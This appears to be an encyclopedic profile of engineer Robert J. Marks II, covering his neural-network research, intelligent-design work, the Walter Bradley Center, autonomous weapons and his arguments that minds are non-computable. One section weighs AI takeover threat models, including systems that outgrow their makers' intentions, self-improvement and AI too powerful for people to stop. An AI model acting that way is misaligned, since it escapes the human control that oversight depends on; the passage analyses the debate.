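# Robert J. Marks II: Engineer, Director of the Walter Bradley Center and Critic of Claims for AI

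## Engineering, the IEEE and evolutionary informatics, 1977 to 2017

Robert J. Marks II (born 1950) is an American electrical engineer, Distinguished Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Baylor University in Waco, Texas, and a persistent critic of large claims for artificial intelligence. Since 2018 he has directed the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Intelligent design is the claim, which mainstream science rejects, that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things.

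Marks is best known for his view that AI, "both now and in the future, will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He wrote this in a letter offering talks to a lecture programme of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers (Marks, 2026). In the letter he also calls current AI incredible and predicts that it will change the way people do everything.

Marks spent the 1980s and 1990s training neural networks, led the IEEE's organisation for the subject and edited its journal. Few others who have argued that machines cannot think have a similar record. It is a good reason to listen to him on how neural networks work, but it is less clear whether it also lends weight to his views on minds.

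### Forecasting electricity demand

Marks earned a doctorate at Texas Tech University in 1977 and joined the University of Washington in Seattle that December, staying until 2003. His early work was on detecting signals, recovering them when parts are missing, and processing them with light. By the end of the 1980s he was also working on neural networks, which are programs made of connected numerical units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections.

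An electricity company forecasts tomorrow's demand to decide how much generating capacity to keep running in reserve. The methods of the time either extrapolated past demand or fitted a formula relating demand to temperature, usually a straight line or a few joined straight lines. In *Electric Load Forecasting Using An Artificial Neural Network*, Park, El-Sharkawi and colleagues (1991) tried using a neural network to find the relationship without choosing a formula in advance. Marks was the third of the five authors.

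Their simplest network forecast a day's peak demand from that day's average, highest and lowest temperatures. All three go to each of five "hidden" units, which sit between input and output. A hidden unit multiplies each temperature by a weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and outputs 1/(1 + e^−s), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as s increases. One output unit does the same with the five hidden values to produce the forecast. Counting only the connections, the network has twenty adjustable weights.

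Training sets those twenty numbers. The program runs a past day through the network, compares the forecast with the demand the company recorded, and works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. In symbols, the weight from unit i to unit j changes by ε·δ_j·o_i, where o_i is the value unit i passed on, δ_j is unit j's share of the error, and ε sets the size of the step. Engineers call the procedure backpropagation. The weights come to reflect that cold days raise demand without anyone writing a rule that says so. On a workstation of the day, training took three to seven hours, and each forecast then took a few thousandths of a second.

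Puget Sound Power and Light Company supplied hourly temperatures and loads for the Seattle and Tacoma area from November 1988 to January 1989. The team set aside five sets of six ordinary weekdays for testing. The average error on those days was 2.04% for peak demand and 1.68% for the day's total. A larger network also used the hour and the loads and temperatures of the two preceding hours, and forecast demand one hour ahead with an error of 1.40%.

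The company's own forecasts extended further ahead, and Park and colleagues could compare the two methods at three lead times on one of the test sets.

| Hours ahead | Network's average error | Company's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.79% | 2.72% |
| 21 | 2.65% | 6.44% |
| 24 | 2.06% | 4.22% |

At 24 hours, the network had half the error of the company's method, without the cloud and humidity readings that method used. At 18 hours, the company's method was very slightly better. These results come from only six winter weekdays, so one odd day could shift an average considerably. The team also tried several network sizes and kept the most accurate. If it judged accuracy on the test days, the published errors are a little too low.

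Marks also co-wrote a second study for the same company, *Short Term Electric Load Forecasting Using An Adaptively Trained Layered Perceptron* (El-Sharkawi, Oh and colleagues, 1991). Its result was more modest, with a network doing as well as the best commercial forecasting models, but that was enough to make the idea worth pursuing. By 1998 utilities were starting to use neural networks for day-ahead forecasts, according to *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998).

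Some accounts of Marks's career call the 1991 work the first use of a neural network to forecast electricity demand. Park and colleagues do not claim this, and they say earlier work on prediction at Los Alamos inspired them. In a discussion printed with the paper, O. A. Mohammed of Florida International University called the method new, which gives the claim some support but does not show that nobody had done it earlier.

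According to the paper, the network "simply interpolates among the training data", so it will do badly on a day unlike any it trained on. It already had trouble with Mondays and holidays.

### The IEEE posts

Marks's claim to have been the first president of the IEEE Neural Networks Council is better supported. IEEE's *History of Service Manual* (2018) lists R. J. Marks as the Council's president for 1990 and 1991, followed by R. C. Eberhart, and gives no president for any earlier year. However, IEEE's *Computational Intelligence Society*, a web page about the body that grew out of the Council, dates the Council to 1989. The note on Marks in the load-forecasting paper says he chaired an IEEE Neural Network Committee, presumably the Council's forerunner, which may explain why no president is listed for 1989.

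The Council brought together ten IEEE societies, from control systems to biomedical engineering, and its main product was a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*. In the first issue, Rauch thanked "Bob Marks" for his leadership and steady support as Council president (*The Inauguration of a New Publication*, 1990). Marks edited the journal from 1992 to 1997. The IEEE Neural Networks Council's newsletter, *CoNNections*, lists him as both past president and editor.

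In his farewell editorial, *Old Neural-Network Editors Don't Die, They Just Prune Their Hidden Nodes* (1997), Marks counted thirty-six issues in six years. The title is a joke about pruning neural networks. A network with too many hidden nodes can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones, so engineers often start with an oversized network and prune it. Marks's co-authors described doing this in their reply to Mohammed. Two years after Marks left the journal, he and Russell Reed published *Neural Smithing* (MIT Press, 1999), a textbook on training networks in which signals flow one way from input to output, using examples that come with their correct answers.

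Marks has continued to do engineering research. In 2025 he and four colleagues published a conference paper on microwave circuit design that used generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks in which one produces data and the other learns to tell it from real data. They aimed to fill in measurements of how an amplifier behaves as the load on it varies.

### Active information

Marks moved to Baylor in 2003 and began working there with William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who was already a leading advocate of intelligent design. They called their subject evolutionary informatics. They treated Darwinian evolution as a search for a target among many possibilities and studied what makes such a search succeed.

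The starting point is a pair of results by David Wolpert and William Macready, the No Free Lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of search beats blind guessing; a method that gains on some problems must lose on others. Anyone who wants a search to do well therefore has to build in some knowledge of the problem at hand. Active information measures how much that knowledge is worth, as Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, explain. If p is the chance that blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the assisted search does, the active information in bits is

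log₂(q/p).

Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and the searcher may open only one. Blind search succeeds with probability p = 1/1024. Since 1,024 = 2¹⁰, the problem has a difficulty of 10 bits. If a hint correctly narrows the choice to four boxes, the probability rises to q = 1/4. The ratio q/p is 256, or 2⁸, so the hint supplies 8 bits of active information and leaves 2 bits of difficulty. A misleading hint would push q below p and make the active information negative.

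The formula is uncontroversial, and statisticians have used it on problems that have nothing to do with design. "Conservation of information" goes further by also counting the information needed to find the hint. Only one in 256 of the possible sets of four boxes out of 1,024 includes the box with the prize, so a hint picked at random has a 1/256 chance of being good. Finding a good hint blindly therefore takes the same 8 bits that the hint then saves. With a good hint, the chance of picking the right box is 1/4, so the overall chance is 1/256 times 1/4, or 1/1024, the same as without a hint.

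Montañez (2016) proves a general version in *The Famine of Forte*. It covers every possible pairing of a target with a body of information about it, including misleading information. Any fixed search method succeeds with probability q or better on at most a fraction p/q of those pairings. This is because the average chance of success across all the pairings is p, and if more than p/q of them reached q, the average would exceed p.

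Marks and Dembski apply this to biology. They treat mutation and natural selection as a search through an enormous space of possible organisms, in which the ones that work are rare. If evolution reaches those rare targets far more often than blind chance would, they argue, it has active information, which must have a source. Computer simulations of evolution give the argument its most persuasive examples, because a programmer has specified what counts as a good solution and the program moves towards it. Marks later said much the same about creative programs, crediting the programmer with whatever the programs create. The website on which he first presented the work stated openly that its conclusions limited the scope of Darwinism and offered scientific support for intelligent design, as Roach (2007) reported for Baptist Press.

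The weak step in the argument is the move from all possible problems to those found in nature. In most possible problems, finding one good answer gives a searcher no clue about where to look for the next. The physical world seems to be different. Small changes to an organism often have small effects, so a slightly better variant is a useful starting point in the search for an even better one. Suppose the 1,024 boxes stood in a row and each carried a number that rose as one got closer to the prize. Anyone allowed a few tries would find the prize quickly. Such helpful arrangements are a tiny fraction of all the ways to number the boxes, but their rarity hardly matters if the problems found in nature are similarly helpful.

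Marks's own forecasting network is an example. It relied on the assumption that days with similar weather have similar demand, which was very useful in Seattle even though it is no help across every conceivable pattern of demand. Marks could fairly answer that engineers supplied some of the information themselves by choosing temperature as the input, but the regularity they used already existed in the climate and in the habits of the company's customers.

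Montañez, who has shared conference panels with Marks and Dembski, replies that the bound does not depend on how likely each problem is in the real world. Favourable problems remain a small share of the full set whatever their odds, so a search that does well on average must be operating in a world biased towards problems that suit it. Montañez counts that bias as at least as many bits of information as the search gains.

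This is correct, and it shows that the success of a search needs explaining. But a small share of the logical possibilities is a small probability only if the actual world was picked at random from all of them, and the theorem gives no reason to believe it was. If regular physical laws bias the search toward its target, no designer is needed to explain its success. The 8 bits in the example measure how much the odds changed and don't indicate whether a mind changed them.

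Devine (2018), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, makes a related complaint about Dembski's earlier solo work, which proposed a "law of conservation of information" as a new law of thermodynamics. This law is separate from the theorems about search. Devine argues that Dembski's law adds nothing to the second law, under which disorder in a closed system cannot fall. The earth is not a closed system, and sunlight lets order build up on it by natural means. Devine also objects that Dembski's test for design rules out natural laws before it rules out chance, when it should compare natural laws with design. Active information has the same gap, since its formula compares a search only with blind luck.

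A defender of design can also ask why the universe has laws regular enough for evolution to exploit. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer address a version of that question. They take a constant of nature, identify the range of values that would permit life, and calculate how unlikely a random draw would be to fall in that range. The answer depends on the probabilities assigned to values that nobody has observed. This argument is about cosmology and does not bear on natural selection.

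### The dispute at Baylor

Baylor, a Baptist university, had already had one row over intelligent design. Dembski had directed its Michael Polanyi Center, which promoted the idea, from 1999 until Baylor closed it in 2000. The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, blamed the final breakdown partly on a press release in which Dembski boasted that the centre's opponents had "met their Waterloo".

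In 2006 Marks brought Dembski back as a part-time researcher, using a $30,000 gift from the Lifeworks Foundation. The gift papers stated Dembski's role, but the money came through the university's fundraising office rather than its research grants office, and Marks kept the appointment quiet. When the administration learned of it that December, Baylor ended the post and returned the remaining money. Evolution News & Views, a pro-design outlet, protested that research centres almost never return grants and took the decision as a sign of how little Baylor valued academic freedom.

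In June 2007 Marks put the work on a website, the "Evolutionary Informatics Lab", hosted on Baylor's server. On 20 July the Discovery Institute posted a podcast interview with him about it. A week later the dean of engineering, Benjamin Kelley, emailed Marks, citing anonymous complaints and asking that the site be removed. Baylor took it down in early August. *New intelligent design conflict hits BU* (St. Amant, 2007), a report in Baylor's student newspaper, gives each side's case.

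Baylor's explanation was procedural. John Barry, a vice president, said that professors who post research on the university's site must either have the backing of their department, school or dean, or make clear that they are working independently. Marks had done neither, and Barry said the subject of the research was not a factor. Marks's lawyer, John Gilmore, answered that other professors' sites carried no disclaimer and had been left alone. Gilmore said Marks was willing to add one and believed after a meeting on 9 August that this would settle the matter, but Baylor then made further demands.

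These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side allowed. Barry also told St. Amant that Baylor did not look for unapproved pages and acted on whatever came to its attention. According to *Not so fast*, an article in the Christian news magazine WORLD, this site came to Baylor's attention through complaints about its conclusions on Darwinian evolution. Even a neutrally worded rule will affect unpopular work most if the university applies it in response to complaints. But Baylor had a real interest in not appearing to endorse a claim that most scientists reject, and a disclaimer was a small thing to ask.

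The site moved to a server outside the university, and *Expelled* (2008), a film sympathetic to intelligent design, brought the dispute to a wider audience. Marks remained a professor at Baylor. In 2017 he, Dembski and Winston Ewert published the book *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*. Marks became director of the Center a year later.

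## Directing the Walter Bradley Center and speaking on AI's dangers, from 2018

After the dispute at Baylor, Marks had two close allies, Dembski and the engineer Walter Bradley, who had taught at Texas A&M and then at Baylor. Marks recalled in an interview with AI and Faith, *Talking with Robert Marks, Director of the Walter Bradley Center*, that Dembski later went into business and paid to start a research centre in Bradley's name. The centre became part of the Discovery Institute, where both men already had close ties. Bradley had co-written *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), a critique of scientific theories of how life began that later advocates of intelligent design took as a founding text.

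The institute announced the Center in June 2018. In the announcement, Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*, it asked whether human beings bear evidence of purpose or are "meat-clad robots". It also promised to look at jobs, privacy, addictive products and Stephen Hawking's warnings of catastrophe. The Center launched on 11 July. According to Mind Matters, Dembski could not attend, so Marks, as director, read Dembski's speech.

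The Walter Bradley Center's stated mission is to explore AI's benefits and challenges "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that people differ in kind from machines and animals. The Center says everyone knows deep down that people are not machines, but that faulty thinking can lead them to believe otherwise. It therefore starts from the conclusion that Marks argues for. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he believes the mathematics of computing supports them. But the Center is an advocate on this question, and its publications present one side's case.

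### The director's work

The Center publishes Mind Matters, a news site and podcast. Marks hosts the podcast and writes for the site. The science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the written part, according to the site's *About* page. Marks's guests have included the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and Paul Werbos, an originator of backpropagation, the method Marks used to train his forecasting networks. Marks told AI and Faith that the site drew a couple of million hits a year.

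He also writes a column for Newsmax, a conservative American news outlet, and speaks regularly at COSM, a technology conference near Seattle organised by George Gilder, co-founder of the Discovery Institute. He has appeared on panels with people whose views are very different from his, including Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer who had said that a company chatbot was sentient. In February 2023 Marks discussed whether ChatGPT was conscious on the television programme *The Agenda* with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

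Over three days in March 2020, Marks gave briefings in Washington on AI and electronic warfare, the contest to control the radio spectrum by jamming, detecting or deceiving an enemy's signals. He spoke at the offices of the Texas senators John Cornyn and Ted Cruz, and briefed Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, at the White House. He also visited two conservative think tanks, the Hudson Institute and the Heritage Foundation. The Defense Department was then funding his own research in the field, on radar that adapts to its surroundings.

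In April 2024 he returned to meet Republican Representatives Neal Dunn, Gregory Murphy and Pete Sessions. Biles writes in the Mind Matters article *Robert J. Marks Discusses Artificial Intelligence in D.C* that Dunn sat on the House task force on AI and had co-sponsored a bill to require watermarks on deepfakes. Biles describes friendly conversations but reports no resulting change in policy.

Marks was still director in January 2026, and the *Mind Matters* podcast was still appearing that June, though some of its episodes reused older material. Audible labels the 21 March episode an archive episode and the 18 April one a "bingecast", apparently several earlier instalments run together. The latest episode listed by CastFox, a podcast directory, is a 4 June conversation with Donald Wunsch, an engineer at Missouri University of Science and Technology. It lasts more than four hours, according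 to Audible, and seems to combine a six-part series from the previous winter.

### The case for killer robots

Marks's most widely publicised work for the Center in its early years was *The Case for Killer Robots* (Marks, 2020), a short position paper. It argues that the United States must keep developing weapons that use AI to kill, including some that can act without a human operator. Marks gave more than thirty radio and television interviews about the paper in five weeks.

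Marks begins his case with history, arguing that better technology wins wars and shortens them, and that fear of it can prevent them. He credits the atomic bomb with saving his uncle, a paratrooper, from a near-suicidal mission in Japan. In 1988 Marks held a Navy grant connected with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. He believes Soviet fear of the plan helped end the Cold War, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

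Marks then argues that a ban would not work. Russia, China and Iran are pursuing military AI, and he expects them to ignore a treaty when it suits them. He also argues that inspectors could not catch them, because much of the software for an autonomous weapon is free online, whereas a nuclear programme needs large, distinctive plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium. In the ITIF podcast *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks* (2020), he cited a Connecticut teenager who had armed a small drone for about $500.

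Marks writes that a person should supervise autonomous weapons whenever possible, but that sometimes nobody can. An enemy may jam the radio link, or cave walls or deep water may block it. Two swarms of drones may fight in thousandths of a second, or too many missiles may arrive at once for a crew to respond to each. Marks says AI has no more ethics of its own than a toaster, and in every case he assigns responsibility to the programmers, the testers and the commander who decides to use the weapon.

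Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to stop them before they spread. In Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said the remedy was to "ban them." Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) focuses mainly on the danger to civilians.

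Their best reply to Marks draws on his own examples and concessions. A treaty could leave many of his examples legal, such as missile defences and drones that map a cave. The hard case is a weapon that selects and kills people without anyone's approval. Marks concedes that such weapons are difficult to test, because wars offer far fewer opportunities for trials than roads do for self-driving cars. He also expects an intelligent enemy to look for situations the designers missed. If a weapon then killed civilians in a way that no careful person foresaw, Marks would call it an accident, and nobody would have to answer for the deaths.

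His point about verification is stronger but not decisive, because states have outlawed weapons that are easy to hide. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers, even though lasers are common. Marks could answer that blinding lasers were never worth much in battle, so states lost little by giving them up, while autonomy may decide who wins. That seems right, and it is the best reason to doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold in a major war. The technology's low price also weakens part of his case. A large American arsenal will not do much to deter a terrorist with a $500 drone, so this example supports building defences more than building killer robots.

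In a January 2020 opinion article, summarised in Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks* (2020), Marks predicted that campaigns for a ban would restrain only the United States. Events in November 2026 partly bore out his prediction. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the laser protocol belongs, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Midway through the meeting, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose content and legal status remain open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

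Russia behaved as Marks would have expected. But Løvold's title indicates that the United States was also among those blocking the rules, so six years of campaigning had not constrained it. The 98 states could still write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### Counting what can go wrong

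*The Case for Killer Robots* warns that the number of situations a weapon may face can grow exponentially as the weapon becomes more complex. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) gives the mathematics. The Center partly funded the paper, which appeared online in 2021 and in print a year later. It defines complexity by the number of sensors a system has and the number of conditions it works in. A contingency is one combination of sensor readings and conditions.

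Their example is a washing machine with two sensors. One reads the load as light or heavy and the other reads the water as mildly or very dirty, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 contingencies. A given design either washes well or fails in each contingency, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, only one of which is success in all four.

Each additional two-valued sensor doubles the number of contingencies. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ contingencies and 2 to the power 2ⁿ patterns. Conditions outside the machine also multiply the total. For example, a room that may be cold, medium or hot triples it.

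This is the worst case, in which the right action depends on all the readings together. If each sensor works independently of the others, engineers can check them one at a time, and the contingencies add up instead of multiplying. The table compares the two cases, excluding outside conditions.

| Two-valued sensors | Contingencies, all readings combined | Patterns of success and failure, all readings combined | Contingencies, sensors independent |
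|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 6.7 × 10³¹⁵⁶⁵² | 40 |

Haug and colleagues expect most real systems to fall between the two extremes. Their example of a well-built complex system is Aegis, a US Navy combat system made up of loosely connected parts. When its crew arrives in a new area, they can test how it responds to the surroundings while a hardware switch prevents it from firing. Expertise also reduces the testing needed, since an engineer who knows which detergent is the hardest to work with can test only that one. These sensible recommendations support Marks's advice to give autonomous weapons narrow tasks.

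The paper's list of real failures fits the mathematics less well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the designers had not planned for jaywalkers. IBM's Watson, playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, repeated an answer that the host had just ruled wrong. Self-driving cars have mistaken plastic bags for rocks or deer. Haug and colleagues class all three as "overlooked knowns", things the designers should have thought of. Designers can overlook something as common as people crossing the road without facing an astronomical number of contingencies.

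The paper ends by calling the analysis especially troubling for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Such a system would have to be complex, so it would face more contingencies than anyone could check. Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity*, a write-up of a podcast in which Marks interviewed Haug, also presents this as a problem for AGI.

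The count is right, but a large count does not show that a system will fail. In the paper's image example, Haug and colleagues treat each pixel of a 100-by-100-pixel picture as a sensor with 768 possible readings, which gives 768¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴, possible pictures. The correct figure is higher, about 10⁷²²⁴⁷, because they add the 256 levels of red, green and blue when they should multiply them. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these pictures, yet programs that classify images work well enough for everyday use.

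They work because almost all of those pictures are meaningless static, as Haug and colleagues themselves point out, and because similar pictures usually deserve the same label. A network can therefore learn from examples and do well on pictures it has never seen. It can also learn the wrong thing, as when one network in the paper told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But the researchers found that fault by testing, without checking every possible image.

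The amount of testing needed also does not depend on the number of contingencies. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests in a row, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers can then be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, whether there are a million contingencies or 10⁷²²⁴⁷. Ruling out rare disasters takes far more tests, and the method fails if the future stops resembling the sample. Marks makes this last point well in *The Case for Killer Robots*, noting that an enemy will deliberately change the conditions an AI learned from. His worry is therefore much more serious for weapons than for washing machines or photo software.

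The count also fails as an argument against AGI, because it would rule out human general intelligence too. A human eye has more than a hundred million light receptors, so by the same reckoning people face far more contingencies than any washing machine or car. Yet they have general intelligence, even though they make mistakes. The paper gives a good reason to expect that AGI would sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, but no reason to think it can't be built.

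Haug and colleagues wrote that unintended contingencies remained a major obstacle to self-driving cars that can drive anywhere, and that some developers had given up. By 2026 people in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, could hail a driverless Waymo taxi. These taxis operate only in areas the company has prepared for, which is much the same kind of limit the paper recommends, so they do not refute its claim about driving anywhere. But they show that a self-driving car can be useful long before anyone has checked every contingency. Marks had already accepted this in 2020, when he wrote that driverless cars would always kill some people and might be adopted once they killed significantly fewer than human drivers do.

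### Which dangers to worry about

Marks thinks the dangers of AI come from the people who make and use it. He told AI and Faith that designers must ensure a system does what they built it to do and no more, while users must decide whether a particular use is right. In April 2023 he appeared on a Fox News podcast, whose summary gives his view that AI will never become sentient and that the actual danger is bias that people program into it. According to the Audible description of a January 2026 episode of his own podcast, talk of AI taking over the world can distract from risks that are already here.

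Marks dismisses the idea of an AI takeover. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, he calls the search for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, "modern alchemy".

Bias, misuse and careless design have all done harm, and Marks is right to take them seriously. But the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what a system can do and whether people can stop it, not on whether it is conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to halt work on superhuman AI, argue this way in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards it, whether or not it feels anything, as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

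Two of Marks's own examples support them. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that homed in on engine noise and could turn round and sink the submarine that had launched them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system called Oko mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the distrust of the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, may be all that prevented a nuclear war. Neither machine was conscious or understood what it was doing. A takeover by AI would also be a failure of design in Marks's sense, since the system would be doing more than its makers intended. And if unforeseen behaviour multiplies with complexity, as he argues, very capable and general systems should worry him more than simple ones.

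Marks has one argument that bears directly on takeover, because it concerns what AI can do. In the usual account of a singularity, AI writes better AI, which writes better AI in turn. Marks says this cannot happen because it would take creativity, which he believes no program can have. If he is correct, AI could not improve itself without limit, though people could still build a system too powerful for them to control.

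## The argument that human minds are not computable, from 2022

Besides creativity, Marks says machines will never have several other abilities, including understanding, emotion and consciousness. He gives one general reason for all of them in *Non-Computable You*, a book for general readers that the Discovery Institute's press published in June 2022. Marks (2022) sets out the core of the argument in four steps in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from the book's first chapter.

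1. Computers can only run algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures.
2. Some things are provably beyond any algorithm.
3. Some of what people do and experience is among those things.
4. So no computer will ever do or experience them.

Marks still held this view in January 2026, when he wrote to the lecture programme of the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society offering a talk with the book's title. In the letter he praised "incredible" and disruptive technology, including large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. But he compared AI's limits to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. He thinks no improvement in AI will make it understand, just as no improvement in the compass will make the trisection possible.

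### What no program can do

Marks's example of an algorithm is a recipe for German chocolate cake. Algorithms can include chance, as Monopoly does with its dice, so a chatbot that picks its words partly at random is still running one. Faster hardware doesn't let a computer go beyond algorithms either. In Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 47*, a podcast interview, Marks cites the Church–Turing thesis. He says the simple machine Alan Turing described in the 1930s could do anything today's computers can do, given enough time. He adds that this covers future computers only if they work on the same principle as today's.

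The first step is sound, and it holds for neural networks too. Training Marks's forecasting network was a step-by-step procedure, and so was each forecast.

The second step is a theorem of Turing's. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether some mechanical procedure could answer every question in a broad class of mathematics. VoegelinView's *The Halting Problem* explains that Turing found that none could, by asking whether a program could tell which other programs eventually stop. A program that counts up to 100 stops, and one that counts upwards without limit never does. Running a program can't settle every case, because one that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

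Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, H, which takes the text of any program and its input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D.

- D takes the text of a program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when its input is its own text.
- If the prediction is "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
- If the prediction is "runs for ever", D stops.

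When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Programs can still give the right answer in a great many cases. What they can't do is get every case right.

### Whether people can do better

Turing's proof does not show that people can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. A short program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it stops means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians failed to do for more than 250 years. Marks's comparison with geometry has the same gap, since neither people nor machines can trisect every angle with a compass and straightedge.

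So Marks needs a separate reason to think that people can do what algorithms can't. He says his arguments echo those of Roger Penrose, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, whose book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) influenced him greatly.

Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could apply. Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, it could also prove the opposite. So if F is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. If all human mathematical reasoning came from some such F, mathematicians could work out G for that F and see that it was true, even though F could not prove it. Penrose concludes that no algorithm captures mathematical understanding.

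The argument requires mathematicians to know that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, they can see only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which a computer can also derive. Knowing that a simple system is consistent may be easy, but here F would be the whole of human mathematical reasoning, which nobody has written down. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if people reasoned by a consistent algorithm, they would be unable to prove that their own reasoning was consistent, and as far as anyone can tell, they cannot prove it.

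Penrose replied in a second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that individual slips don't matter because mathematicians can find and correct them. His argument concerns the reasoning they accept after careful checking, which he finds very hard to believe is unsound. This answers the objection that people are careless, but his argument also requires people to know that their underlying principles are consistent, and a good record of catching mistakes only makes that likely.

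The computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?*, the draft of one side of a debate book, that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical idea. He says no such argument is as generally accepted as the one for the halting problem. He therefore sees no known logical reason why AI must fail, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it will succeed. The computability of intelligence is also unproven. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), whose criticism of AI has nothing to do with intelligent design, calls it an "unfounded assumption" in *Artificial Intelligence*. But Marks needs a proof for his own claim because he says "never".

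Marks also uses only part of Penrose's view. In a 2022 radio interview, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing* (2022), he said that Penrose agreed with him, and that anyone who thinks natural laws explain everything has no choice but to expect artificial general intelligence. Penrose is a counterexample to the second claim. In *Emperor's new mind*, an article about the book, Penrose (1990) wrote that mental states depend on "those same physical laws that govern inanimate objects", but he thinks some of those laws are not computable.

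With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose later proposed that the relevant physics takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells. Marks discussed their theory in Mind Matters' *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable* (2018), pointing out that a computer could not simulate such a process. That follows if the theory is right, but the theory requires undiscovered physics, because an ordinary computer can simulate known quantum mechanics, however slowly. If brains did use such physics, engineers might one day build a machine that used it too, though it would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

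### The taste of a lemon

Much of Marks's own case for the third step rests on what philosophers call qualia, experiences such as taste and pain, rather than on Gödel. He writes that someone who bites into a lemon can describe its chemistry to a man born without taste or smell but cannot give him the experience. Marks had heard that bone-setting hurts, but feeling a doctor pull the bones of his broken wrist into line was very different. He argues that if nobody can explain an experience to a person who lacks the right senses, nobody can write a program that duplicates it. In a passage from *Salvo* magazine quoted by Mind Matters (2023), he calls an experience of this kind "nonalgorithmic and therefore non-computable".

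This gives "non-computable" a new meaning. In Turing's proof, it describes a question with definite answers that no procedure always gets right. The taste of a lemon is not a question, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Being unable to explain how we do something also doesn't show that an algorithm can't do it. Few people can say how they recognise a friend's face, yet in *The Software of the Gaps*, another excerpt from the book, Marks (2022) accepts that AI can recognise faces and that it never forgets one, although he does.

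Marks could fairly answer that recognising a face is a task, whereas tasting a lemon is an experience. But in his own example of a cake recipe, the cake comes from following the recipe, not from hearing it. Similarly, we cannot tell from the failure of words to convey a taste whether a machine that carried out the right process would experience it. The machine might still feel nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether any process in a machine could produce experience, and the halting problem does not settle the question.

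Marks also concludes that copying a mind into a computer could transfer only the computable part of a person, and that the result would not be a person. This conclusion depends on the same third step.

### Understanding

Marks (2025) writes in *Grok Confesses* that a computer can add 7 and 9 but does not understand what they mean. He supports this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, which he calls one of the most powerful arguments for his view. He was already using it in 2019.

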